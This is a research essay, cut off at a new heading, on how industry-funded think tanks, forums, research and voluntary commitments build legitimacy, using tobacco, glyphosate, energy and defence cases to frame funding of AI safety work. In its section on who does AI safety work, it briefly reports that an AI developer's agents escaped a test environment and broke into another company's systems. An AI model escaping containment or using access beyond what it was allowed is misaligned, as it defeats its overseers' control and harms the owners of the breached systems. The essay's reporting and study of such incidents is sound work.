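# Industry-Funded Legitimacy Infrastructure in AI Safety and How to Detect Its Influence

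## What legitimacy infrastructure is and how it can exert influence

Legitimacy infrastructure is the set of lasting bodies and programmes that make an industry's conduct appear responsible or normal. It includes think tanks, industry forums, standards bodies, funded research and voluntary commitments. Tobacco, chemical, energy and defence companies have all funded it, often while their products were under suspicion. Companies that build artificial intelligence now fund it too. Much of what they fund is called AI safety, meaning research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them.

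The term "legitimacy infrastructure" does not imply bad faith. A committee of company engineers may write a good standard, and a company may fund a laboratory because it wants to know what the research will find. One has to examine each body individually to find out whether it also biases what lawmakers and the public believe.

### The five parts

Think tanks publish policy research and present it to officials. British American Tobacco used one, the European Policy Centre in Brussels, to try to change how the European Union makes its rules. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) lists the centre among the third parties that concealed the tobacco industry's involvement.

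Competing companies can also act together through an industry forum. The obvious case in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. Its *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their fees fund the forum, and their representatives sit on its operating board. The forum does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*.

Standards bodies write technical rules that others adopt, such as limits on how much of a substance workplace air may contain. Two prominent members of the American National Standards Institute's Committee on Toxic Dusts and Gases worked for the Lead Industry Association. Legg and colleagues report that the two used their positions on the committee to campaign for weaker limits on lead in workplace air.

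Funded research is the most familiar part of legitimacy infrastructure. ExxonMobil contributed to the $225 million Global Climate and Energy Project at Stanford University, then advertised its relationship with the "best minds" and spoke of a "lively debate" about climate change.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. In each framework, the company names the dangerous capabilities it will watch for and the steps it will take if a model reaches them, so it also chooses which dangers count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) points out that companies design these frameworks internally and that the frameworks converge on the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss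 of control. Most have no trigger for racial or other discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

### What a company can gain

Companies benefit most obviously from funding research when it produces findings they like. The American Plastics Council funded a review that found no toxicity from low levels of bisphenol A, a plastic ingredient used in food cans. Critics later noticed that the review included only a minority of the available studies. A company may benefit just as much when researchers study a question that suits it. Alcohol producers have funded research on alcohol education, which directs attention to drinkers and away from rules for sellers.

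Companies also use spokespeople. Coca-Cola created the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness so that it could address health professionals about nutrition under another name. A seat in rule-making gives companies even more influence. British American Tobacco, along with chemical and fossil fuel companies, promoted European reforms that made consulting "stakeholders" mandatory, which gave companies a right to be heard early in disputes about their own products.

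Legitimacy infrastructure can delay a law, sometimes through a rule that looks merely technical. In the 1990s, tobacco companies lobbied unsuccessfully for European regulators to disregard any exposure that did not at least double the risk of disease (a relative risk of two). Second-hand smoke carries a relative risk of about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the rule would have prevented regulators from acting on it, however good the studies were.

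### The Science for Profit Model

Most of these cases come from a catalogue that Legg and colleagues, public health researchers at the University of Bath, compiled from 68 works on corporate influence over science in eight industries: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco. The team divided five broad strategies into 19 narrower ones, and those into 64 specific practices.

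| Broad strategy | Narrower strategies | Specific practices | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence how scientists conduct and publish research | 6 | 15 | In the 1930s the silica industry funded a journal, which agreed to publish the industry's abstracts |
| Influence how people interpret it | 4 | 14 | Industry-funded scientists reanalysed data on beryllium and lung cancer until the excess was no longer significant |
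| Influence how far it reaches | 5 | 24 | A public relations firm arranged over 400 media interviews about dioxin in five months |
| Shape how policymakers use it | 2 | 5 | Philip Morris drove a US law that let companies challenge the science behind agencies' decisions |
| Manufacture trust in the industry | 2 | 6 | Philip Morris weighed whether a research grant would improve its own credibility |

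Manufacturing trust is the strategy closest to what legitimacy infrastructure does, and the Bath team treats it as the support for the other four. A company can manufacture trust by displaying its connection to an organization it funds or by hiding it, and tobacco companies did both. Some companies display the connection. Novartis gave $50 million to a plant biology department at the University of California, Berkeley, Coca-Cola became a corporate partner of the American Dietetic Association, and gambling companies made voluntary contributions to the Responsible Gambling Trust. In each case some of the recipient's good name may pass to the donor, and the donor starts to look like a natural participant in research on the harms it causes. Hiding the connection makes more sense once a company's name has become a liability.

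The catalogue's authority depends on how its makers built it. They searched three databases, followed up bibliographies, asked specialists for recommendations and set web alerts. They began with six labels from an earlier study of five industries: fund, publish, suppress, distort public discourse, set standards and disseminate. They then coded the works line by line, adding a label whenever a practice fitted none of the existing ones. One researcher did the first coding, and another recoded a fifth of the papers. When they saw a gap in the scheme, they searched for literature to fill it.

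That is a sensible way to list what companies do, but it cannot show how often they do it, because the sample included only works that investigated corporate strategies for influencing science. Thousands of uneventful grants were therefore left out. The model also does not measure the strategies' effects. The team drew the arrows from strategy to weaker policy based on what each strategy was supposed to achieve, where the literature made that explicit.

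The counts per industry also need care. Tobacco used all 19 narrower strategies and gambling only 10, but this gap may partly reflect the internal documents that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. Legg and colleagues warn that a blank means they found no evidence of a practice, not that nobody did it. The paper's text lists all eight industries as shaping policymaking and only five as manufacturing trust, but its table has these counts the other way round, and the totals match the table. So every industry in the sample manufactured trust. AI is not among the eight, and no comparable release of documents exists for it.

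### Four kinds of influence

Some kinds of influence can occur without anyone planning them, although a list of strategies tends to suggest a plan, so it helps to distinguish four kinds.

Outcome bias is the tendency of industry-tied studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder. An industry tie is any link, such as funding, employment, collaboration, equity or privileged access, between a person or body and a company with a stake in the findings. The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies. The review rated the evidence for that figure as low in quality. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding, so an ordinary quality review would probably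 miss the difference.

Outcome bias can come from individually defensible choices as well as from suppressed results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the thresholds in two pieces of research on Facebook. Both use a p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least this large if there were no real effect. Meta's researchers accepted any p-value below 0.1 when they measured benefits to well-being. When a team of Meta staff and academics looked for effects on the 2020 US election, it applied a strict correction for having run many tests. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a raw p-value of 0.015 and a corrected one of 0.076. The team reported no significant effect, though the result would have met the threshold used for well-being. Correcting for many tests is good practice,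 but here the test for possible harm was stricter than the test for benefit.

Agenda bias is a change in which questions get studied, even if each answer is sound. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study which found that 40% of food industry-sponsored research projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Exercise does matter to health, but someone who read only those projects would get a skewed idea of why people become obese. Similarly, the research committee that US tobacco companies set up in 1954 supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work on asbestos and lung cancer was correct and important, but also useful to anyone who wanted to talk about a cause other than cigarettes.

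*Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, a 2017 paper by Holman and Bruner, uses medical history and formal modelling to describe industrial selection, in which a company influences a field by choosing which scientists to fund. Scientists already use different methods, some of which tend to give results that the company likes. The company funds the scientists who use those methods and otherwise leaves them alone. With the money they publish more, run larger studies and train more students, and a system that rewards output promotes them. The field shifts toward their methods without any scientist changing their mind.

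*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts the case of a class of heart drugs. Some researchers tested whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed a reasonable proxy for saving lives, and found that they did. Companies funded this kind of study. Later, researchers who counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die.

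Concealment means hiding a funder or a research result. A front group speaks for an industry while hiding or playing down who pays for it. Companies can also suppress unfavourable results, as Philip Morris did with its research on nicotine addiction in rats. It told its lead scientist to "close down his laboratory, to kill the animals" and never to publish.

Of the four, only deliberate concealment requires dishonesty. Outcome bias may involve dishonesty or grow out of many small judgements. Agenda bias and industrial selection require only a funder with preferences and researchers who believe in their work. Even undeclared funding can be innocent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that many academics had failed to disclose money from technology companies, and attributed this to lax habits in the field. Weatherall and colleagues argue that fraud is a poor tool for a propagandist because it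 is risky and carefully selected real results mislead people just as well. AI safety researchers can therefore be sincere, as most of them surely are, and still be subject to influence, and evidence of that influence would not show that they had lied.

### Who does AI safety work

Companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes do most AI safety research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies with their own teams. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Among the nonprofits are METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that may not be trustworthy. The best-known government institute is the UK AI Security Institute. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collects safety papers from all four kinds of organisation.

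Universities still publish more safety research than companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from universities and 255 from companies between January 2020 and March 2025. But safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (about 20%) than of the universities' (14%). Silva used a language model to sort abstracts from ten leading conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

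Most of these organisations need resources that companies have, such as money, computing power, models and data. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2021, as much as the US government gave to all non-defence academic AI research. A university group that studies the strongest models usually has to work with models it doesn't own, and has far less computing power than their owners. Companies also own the records of how people use those models. A government institute has public money, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it or is legally required to.

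Money and access can combine at the nonprofits. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on its premises. Redwood runs on philanthropy, including a $36.6 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Most of that foundation's money comes from a Facebook fortune, and TNW expects the next wave of donations to come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of the field's large private donors already depends on AI. A grant from someone who became rich at a technology company is a much looser tie than a salary from one.

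Finding out whether any of this changes what the field concludes requires several steps in order. The first is to study older industries, because their internal documents show what to look for. The second is to restate the suspicion about AI as claims that evidence could contradict. The third is to trace ties to industry by examining safety organisations' accounts and who wrote and funded research papers. Only then can anyone test whether funding changes conclusions, or whether it changes what researchers study and repeat. Industry forums and standards committees need a separate method, since they mostly produce rules and positions, and voluntary commitments need to be compared with what companies actually did. The last steps are to examine funding arrangements that might limit influence and to judge what the evidence about AI safety supports so far.

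## How tobacco, chemical, energy and defence companies built it

### Tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss lung cancer. Newspapers were reporting that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, and tobacco shares had fallen. The executives hired John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Hill persuaded them to fund science instead of shunning it, and to use it to give doubters a bigger audience, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

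On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies took out advertisements in more than 400 newspapers under the title "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", said they believed their products were not harmful, and promised to pay for research. A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would distribute the money, and a board of outside scientists would advise it. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the sugar industry had already set up a research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director.

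At least some people inside the companies already took the cancer evidence seriously. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature for his employer and found that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The public did not see his review for decades.

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's name made it clear who paid for it, but the companies' reasons for paying were harder to see. The committee gave grants to capable scientists, and an observer who checked those grants one at a time would have found little wrong. A better clue was how few of them tested whether cigarettes cause disease. The companies also kept the same position while the evidence changed, though this took years to become apparent. In 1954 a careful scientist could still have had doubts. Ten years later the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking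 causes lung cancer in men, but the companies, whose committee was now called the Council for Tobacco Research, went on treating the question as open.

In 1977 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies, including Philip Morris and British American Tobacco, formed the International Committee on Smoking Issues (ICOSI) to coordinate their position on smoking and health internationally. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* (McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone, 2008) reconstructs ICOSI's history from about 1,000 internal documents. Its members endorsed the position that there was a "controversy" about smoking and health, and they agreed to "hold the line" on what each would admit to its own government.

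ICOSI worked mainly through national manufacturers' associations, which the companies valued as a "buffer" between controversy and their brands. By 1984 the organisation, renamed Infotab, had 69 members in 57 countries. It supplied them with position papers and "action kits" for fighting local tobacco laws.

ICOSI's medical research group criticised several of the position papers as biased and inaccurate, and called the plan to pursue only research with favourable results "unethical" and "downright stupid". The board disbanded the group in 1979. ICOSI also commissioned a British firm, METRA, to study whether advertising raised cigarette consumption. METRA found no significant relationship, which suited ICOSI, but it also found that higher prices reduced consumption. METRA refused to drop the price finding, so ICOSI withheld it from the European Commission.

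ICOSI planned a 1981 conference at the University of Pennsylvania on the costs and benefits of regulating consumer products. Six of the eight speakers were industry consultants, and only 22 of the 10,000 people invited came. The proceedings still appeared as a book, which a reader could cite without knowing how few people had attended.

ICOSI avoided a public role, partly to escape the attention of competition authorities, though it was not secret. A health minister would normally have dealt with a national association that seemed to be making its own case. Someone who compared the associations' papers from several countries might have noticed how similar the arguments were.

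### How the tobacco archives opened

Historians can tell this story mainly because of lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and documents filed with the court often become public. Whistleblowers also supplied some tobacco papers. The first research based on the internal documents appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

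In 1998 the major tobacco companies settled with most US states. The Master Settlement Agreement required them to release internal documents, as *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* notes. By 2008 more than 47 million pages were public. The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, barred US-based tobacco companies from re-creating those bodies in form or function, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

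Researchers usually search such an archive by "snowballing", which means searching for an organisation's name, reading the results, and then searching for the people and projects mentioned in them. The method suits an investigator who already has a suspicion, but it can miss whatever nobody thought to look for. The archive is also incomplete. McDaniel and colleagues consider their account conservative because tobacco companies had a history of destroying documents.

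Even a full archive shows what a company wanted more clearly than what it achieved. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the … Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) describes how Philip Morris approached a committee that was advising the US government on supposedly less harmful tobacco products. The company's lawyers compiled a report on each committee member, listing publications and sponsors. Its consultants suggested setting up a parallel expert panel that could later bring Philip Morris into the discussion. The tobacco companies were pleased with the committee's report. But Tan and colleagues, who had about 1,000 industry documents and 80 files from the committee's parent body, concluded that they could not establish whether these efforts had affected it.

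### A tobacco foundation studied from the outside

The American rulings did not bind Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States. In 2017 it launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged nearly a billion dollars to it. The foundation presented itself as an independent scientific organisation.

For *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) spent four years collecting over 700 items, most of them public, including tax returns, lists of grantees, staff profiles, conference slides and journal articles. They had no archive to draw on, which makes their study a closer model for work on AI than anything based on the tobacco archive.

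Much of the best evidence was in the foundation's "pledge agreement" with Philip Morris International. The 2018 version wrote agenda bias into the contract by making the money conditional on a focus on "tobacco harm reduction", which in practice favours products such as e-cigarettes over measures that would reduce sales. It also described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. In 2020 the wording became "free from improper influence", and a new clause allowed the foundation to exchange information with its donor. The change does not prove that the company used this extra latitude, though it is hard to see why else anyone would have asked for it.

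Legg and colleagues also found undeclared conflicts of interest in journal editing and peer review. In 2020 *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine papers on the world tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's grantees or staff. The journal did not declare that its editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine papers. On a platform where authors invite their own reviewers, the foundation invited one of its grantees, who gave a wholly positive review and declared no conflict. The other reviewer asked for several revisions.

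The team checked the foundation against the 17 strategies in the team's own Science for Profit Model, and people who search for known strategies tend to find some. Someone who rejects the model would still have to explain the contract and the undeclared ties.

In a separate survey described by the University of Bath, researchers tested whether a third party changes what the public thinks. They asked 1,580 UK residents to rate their trust in Philip Morris International, the foundation or Cancer Research UK from 1 (no trust) to 7 (complete trust).

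| Organisation rated | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Philip Morris International | 4.66 |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | 5.04 |
| The foundation, once people knew of its tobacco funding | 4.77 |
| Cancer Research UK | 5.79 |

The foundation scored 0.38 points above the company that funded it. Learning about the funding cut that advantage by 0.27 points, or about 70%. So disclosure worked, at least on people who had just been told, but few readers of a newspaper article about e-cigarettes will look up who funded the research.

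The effect is also modest, and part of it may come from the name "Foundation for a Smoke-Free World", which sounds like a health charity. People who have never heard of the foundation can only judge the name. A single survey can't show an increase over time, although the university's announcement suggests that Philip Morris International is increasing trust in its science. The company by itself scored above the midpoint of the scale, which may be more worrying.

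### Chemicals

Chemical companies have also built joint programmes, such as the voluntary safety code Responsible Care, but one of the best-documented cases concerns a single journal article. In April 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The listed authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under present and expected conditions of use.

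Monsanto's staff celebrated the review, and one of them asked whether the team could have Roundup polo shirts. Lisa Drake, who worked in government affairs, thanked seven colleagues for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that she expected the review to become "the" reference on glyphosate safety and planned to use it to defend Roundup worldwide.

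Fifteen years later, Monsanto expected the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, to classify glyphosate as a possible or probable carcinogen, and wanted papers ready to counter that classification. In a February 2015 email, William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, proposed that company staff write sections of a new paper while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded his colleagues that they had handled the Williams, Kroes and Munro paper the same way. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) quotes the email at length.

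Before the Roundup case, British American Tobacco had ghostwritten reports on tobacco advertising bans that appeared under the name of the International Advertising Association in the 1980s, according to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*.

The Monsanto emails became public in 2017 because people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma had sued the company, which had to hand over millions of pages. Before then, an outsider could have seen some warning signs but not who wrote the review. Its acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions", and its conclusion about cancer rested on unpublished Monsanto studies. *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (Jacob, 2025) reports that in 2002 a group of critics wrote to the publisher, Elsevier, about conflicts of interest at the journal, with specific concerns about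 Monsanto.

Exposing the ghostwriting in 2017 did little to reduce the review's influence. Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, studied how the review was used afterwards and summarised their results in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review was in the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by citations, and the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its origins. Public health agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cited it without caveats even after 2017. Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors removed it, arguing that the paper had passed peer review and the journal had never retracted it.

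Kaurov and Oreskes assumed that others had already asked the journal to retract the glyphosate paper and were surprised to learn that nobody had, according to AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*. They wrote to the editors in July 2025. The editors investigated within a month, and the retraction notice appeared in November. Martin van den Berg, the editor responsible, told Retraction Watch (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025) that theirs was the first complaint to reach him directly and that the journal could have acted in 2017.

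The review's effect on regulation is much harder to judge. Citation counts are a poor guide, partly because sources disagree on the number. Retraction Watch gives 614, from the database Web of Science, while *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 1,200. Regulators also say they examined the underlying data rather than relying on the review. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that two disputed reviews, including this one, were among roughly 700 references on mammalian toxicology in its assessment, and that its experts knew about the company links. According to Tri-State Livestock News' *Journal withdrawal of Monsanto glyphosate paper causes furor*, Health Canada said the retraction did not affect its conclusions because it had evaluated the primary data independently.

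The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it never relied on the review, but Krimsky and Gillam found it among the references in the agency's 2016 finding that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer. Mother Jones' *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026) describes an internal memo showing that the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote a separate, influential 2013 paper, and kept relying on it. David Kirkland, one of that paper's two authors, denies that it was ghostwritten.

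Borgert and 65 co-signatories want the journal to reverse the retraction. They point out that van den Berg identified no fraud, and that the cancer studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the authors could not have obtained them. They add that later reviewers who did have those studies reached the same conclusion. These points are reasonable, and the one about data access weakens part of the case for retraction.

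But two of the later reviews they cite also have problems. One is a 2015 paper led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial. David Saltmiras, a Monsanto scientist, wrote in a company memo that he "ghost wrote" it, although the journal listed him as a co-author. The other is a 2016 review by expert panels, who declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed their manuscripts before submission, although Heydens had edited the draft. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating the Greim paper and the 2013 paper. Without the Greim and expert panel reviews, the regulators' own assessments remain, and those are the stronger evidence.

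The critics have interests as well. Gillam worked for U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking for further retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. These ties don't change what the emails mean, but they matter when a critic estimates how much harm the papers did.

None of this settles whether glyphosate causes cancer. IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the EPA and other regulators have disagreed. *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (Gillam, 2026) reports that US officials expanded their review in September 2026, and *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (PBS News, 2026) reports that scientists were still divided in December. A company can ghostwrite a paper whose conclusion is right, but readers lose the ability to tell whether it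 is, because they give the paper extra weight for an independence it didn't have.

### Energy

Exxon's scientists studied global warming from the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the temperature projections that company scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the scientists expected about 0.2 °C of warming per decade, close to the observed rate.

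In public the company stressed uncertainty. It also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed in 1989 to oppose mandatory cuts in emissions. The coalition told politicians and journalists that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. But in a 1995 draft, its own technical advisers wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied", and they found the main contrarian theories unconvincing. The coalition dropped the passage on those theories before distributing the document. The draft surfaced through a lawsuit, and the *New York Times* reported on it in 2009, seven years after the coalition closed.

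The gap between Exxon's research and its advertising was a sign that outsiders could have spotted much earlier, because its scientists published in ordinary journals. Supran and Oreskes compared the two in 2017. About four in five of the company's peer-reviewed papers that took a position accepted that humans were warming the climate, but only 12% of its newspaper advertorials did. Outsiders could make the same comparison for frontier AI developers without leaked documents, because those developers also publish research.

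Energy companies also funded universities. ExxonMobil funded a project at Stanford, and BP gave between $2.1 million and $2.6 million to Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative between 2012 and 2017. In a 2017 internal memo, a public relations firm working with BP described the Princeton partnership as a way of "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon". These examples come from a review by Hiltner and colleagues (2024), which Common Dreams describes as the first on the industry's ties to higher education. The review found only 14 peer-reviewed papers and 21 civil society reports on the subject, published over 20 years.

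Their best-known example is a 2011 study of natural gas by industry-linked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It supported the idea of gas as a "bridge" to cleaner energy, which became US policy, and its lead author, Ernest Moniz, became Energy Secretary in 2013. The sequence suggests that the study influenced policy, but American gas was plentiful and getting cheaper, so the government had other reasons to favour it.

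Comparing many centres is more informative than examining one famous report. Almond, Du and Papp (2022) used software to score the tone of reports from energy centres at 26 universities. Centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres less dependent on that funding were more neutral about gas and favoured solar and hydropower. Industrial selection could produce this pattern, since gas companies have good reason to fund centres that already favour gas.

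Outsiders could often see who the sponsors were, such as BP at Princeton, but not what the contracts said. Hiltner and colleagues complain of a "widespread lack of transparency on funding ties, amounts, and contract details".

### Defence

Defence companies sell a lawful product, and their main customer is the state. Everyone knows that weapons kill people, so the debate is about how many a country needs, which kinds, and when to use them. Think tanks supply much of the expert opinion on all three questions.

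In January 2025, the Quincy Institute, which argues for a more restrained US foreign policy, published a count of five years of funding to 50 leading foreign policy think tanks. The 100 largest Pentagon contractors had given them more than $34 million, foreign governments more than $110 million, and the US government about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it to the RAND Corporation. These are minimum figures, because many think tanks report donations in broad ranges and 18 of the 50 named no donors.

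The contractors' money was concentrated. The Atlantic Council alone received about $10 million of it, whereas an even split would have given each think tank only about $140,000 a year. Contractors therefore seem to matter a great deal to a few organisations. The count doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's recommendations, and the institute that made it has its own position on military spending.

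*No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examined the mechanism more directly, through interviews with nuclear weapons policy analysts and grant managers. It found that funding from companies and governments with a stake in nuclear weapons was widespread in the field and limited intellectual freedom, mostly without open censorship. Some analysts censored themselves. The study also describes "perspective filtering", in which people whose views conflict with those of funders have more trouble finding a place in the field. This resembles industrial selection, but it works through jobs and invitations as well as grants.

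Interviews can mislead, because people who feel constrained may be more willing to talk, and people who have absorbed their funders' outlook may sincerely report that nobody constrains them. But an outside researcher can ask for an interview without waiting for a lawsuit to release internal documents, and such documents seldom record self-censorship.

Neither study contains an equivalent of the METRA finding or the 1995 climate draft. There is also no later measurement, like lung cancer deaths or global temperatures, that could show which think tank was right about nuclear policy. The usual check on a company is weaker here too, because the government that might investigate the funding buys the company's products and pays some of the same think tanks.

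### Common features and differences

All four industries paid to use the credibility of doctors, professors and former officials. Most of those people probably believed what they said, and much of their work was competent. In each industry, outsiders could often find out who paid but rarely on what terms, which is why the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's pledge agreement was so useful. Exposure also had less effect than one might expect. The glyphosate review remained in the literature for eight years after the emails came out, and the foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024 and kept its money.

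These industries differ in ways that affect what to look for in AI. Tobacco is the only one in which a court closed the industry's research bodies and forbade companies to rebuild them. The glyphosate case centred on hidden authorship, in a field where regulators routinely depend on manufacturers' own safety tests. Energy companies play down the harm from their main product and also present themselves as suppliers of the remedy. Hiltner and colleagues contrast this combination with tobacco, which mostly minimised harm, and pharmaceuticals, which mostly claimed benefits. In defence, the state pays for both the product and much of the advice about it.

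Unlike tobacco companies in the 1950s, frontier AI developers publish lists of catastrophic dangers that their own products might pose. A researcher who looked only for denial of danger in AI safety would therefore find little and might wrongly stop looking. Any influence is more likely to lie in which dangers are listed, who gets the money and access to study them, and which remedies people come to regard as reasonable.

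## Turning the suspicion into claims that can be tested

Critics who compare AI safety to the tobacco case disagree about why companies fund safety work. Some think the companies want to avoid regulation, and others think they want to get the laws they prefer. The companies say that the technology may be dangerous and that somebody has to study it. Testing each account requires different evidence, so it helps to state all of them as strongly as possible first.

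### Safety work as reputation

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares how technology and tobacco companies fund universities. It takes from the tobacco literature four goals that research money can serve: making the company look socially responsible, influencing what universities decide and which events they host, influencing the questions that individual scientists ask, and finding receptive academics the company can use.

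They found a parallel in the technology industry for each goal. In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI to study the effects of AI on society. The human rights group Access Now later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a big technology company. Leaked documents showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

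The brothers also searched the public CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for awards or grants from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received at least one. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%). It rose to 32 of 33 when the brothers also counted student funding and past jobs, including internships.

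The paper describes the 58% as "looking to Big Tech for money", which is too strong, because one award at any point in a career was enough to count. Another 16 ethics professors couldn't be classified because they published too little about their funding. The true share could therefore be from 39%, if none of those 16 had taken company money, to 71%, if all of them had.

The comparison with tobacco divided readers. Academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial" (Williams, 2021, *The paper has been very divisive*). Others told the brothers that peer review already protects research from this kind of influence. The brothers replied that public health has peer review too, and nobody there considers it enough protection against tobacco money. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which may get readers' attention but doesn't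 help them weigh the evidence.

The brothers do not claim that technology companies intend to influence academia, because they have no internal documents that could prove intent. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, Abdalla called the problem systemic and said he was not questioning anyone's integrity.

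Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, apply a similar argument to AI safety, although they have ties to a safety group themselves, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They examine evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to trigger the safeguards in their voluntary frameworks, but they also call the science of evaluation "nascent" and treat it as not yet good enough for a law. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models, Anthropic gave this as a reason not to "legislate too prescriptively, too early".

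This is a sharp observation, but both statements could be true. A hospital, for example, can sensibly use a new test before the law requires it. Yew and Judge argue only that a technique can protect people and also help a company avoid regulation, not that evaluations are useless.

### Extreme risk as a distraction

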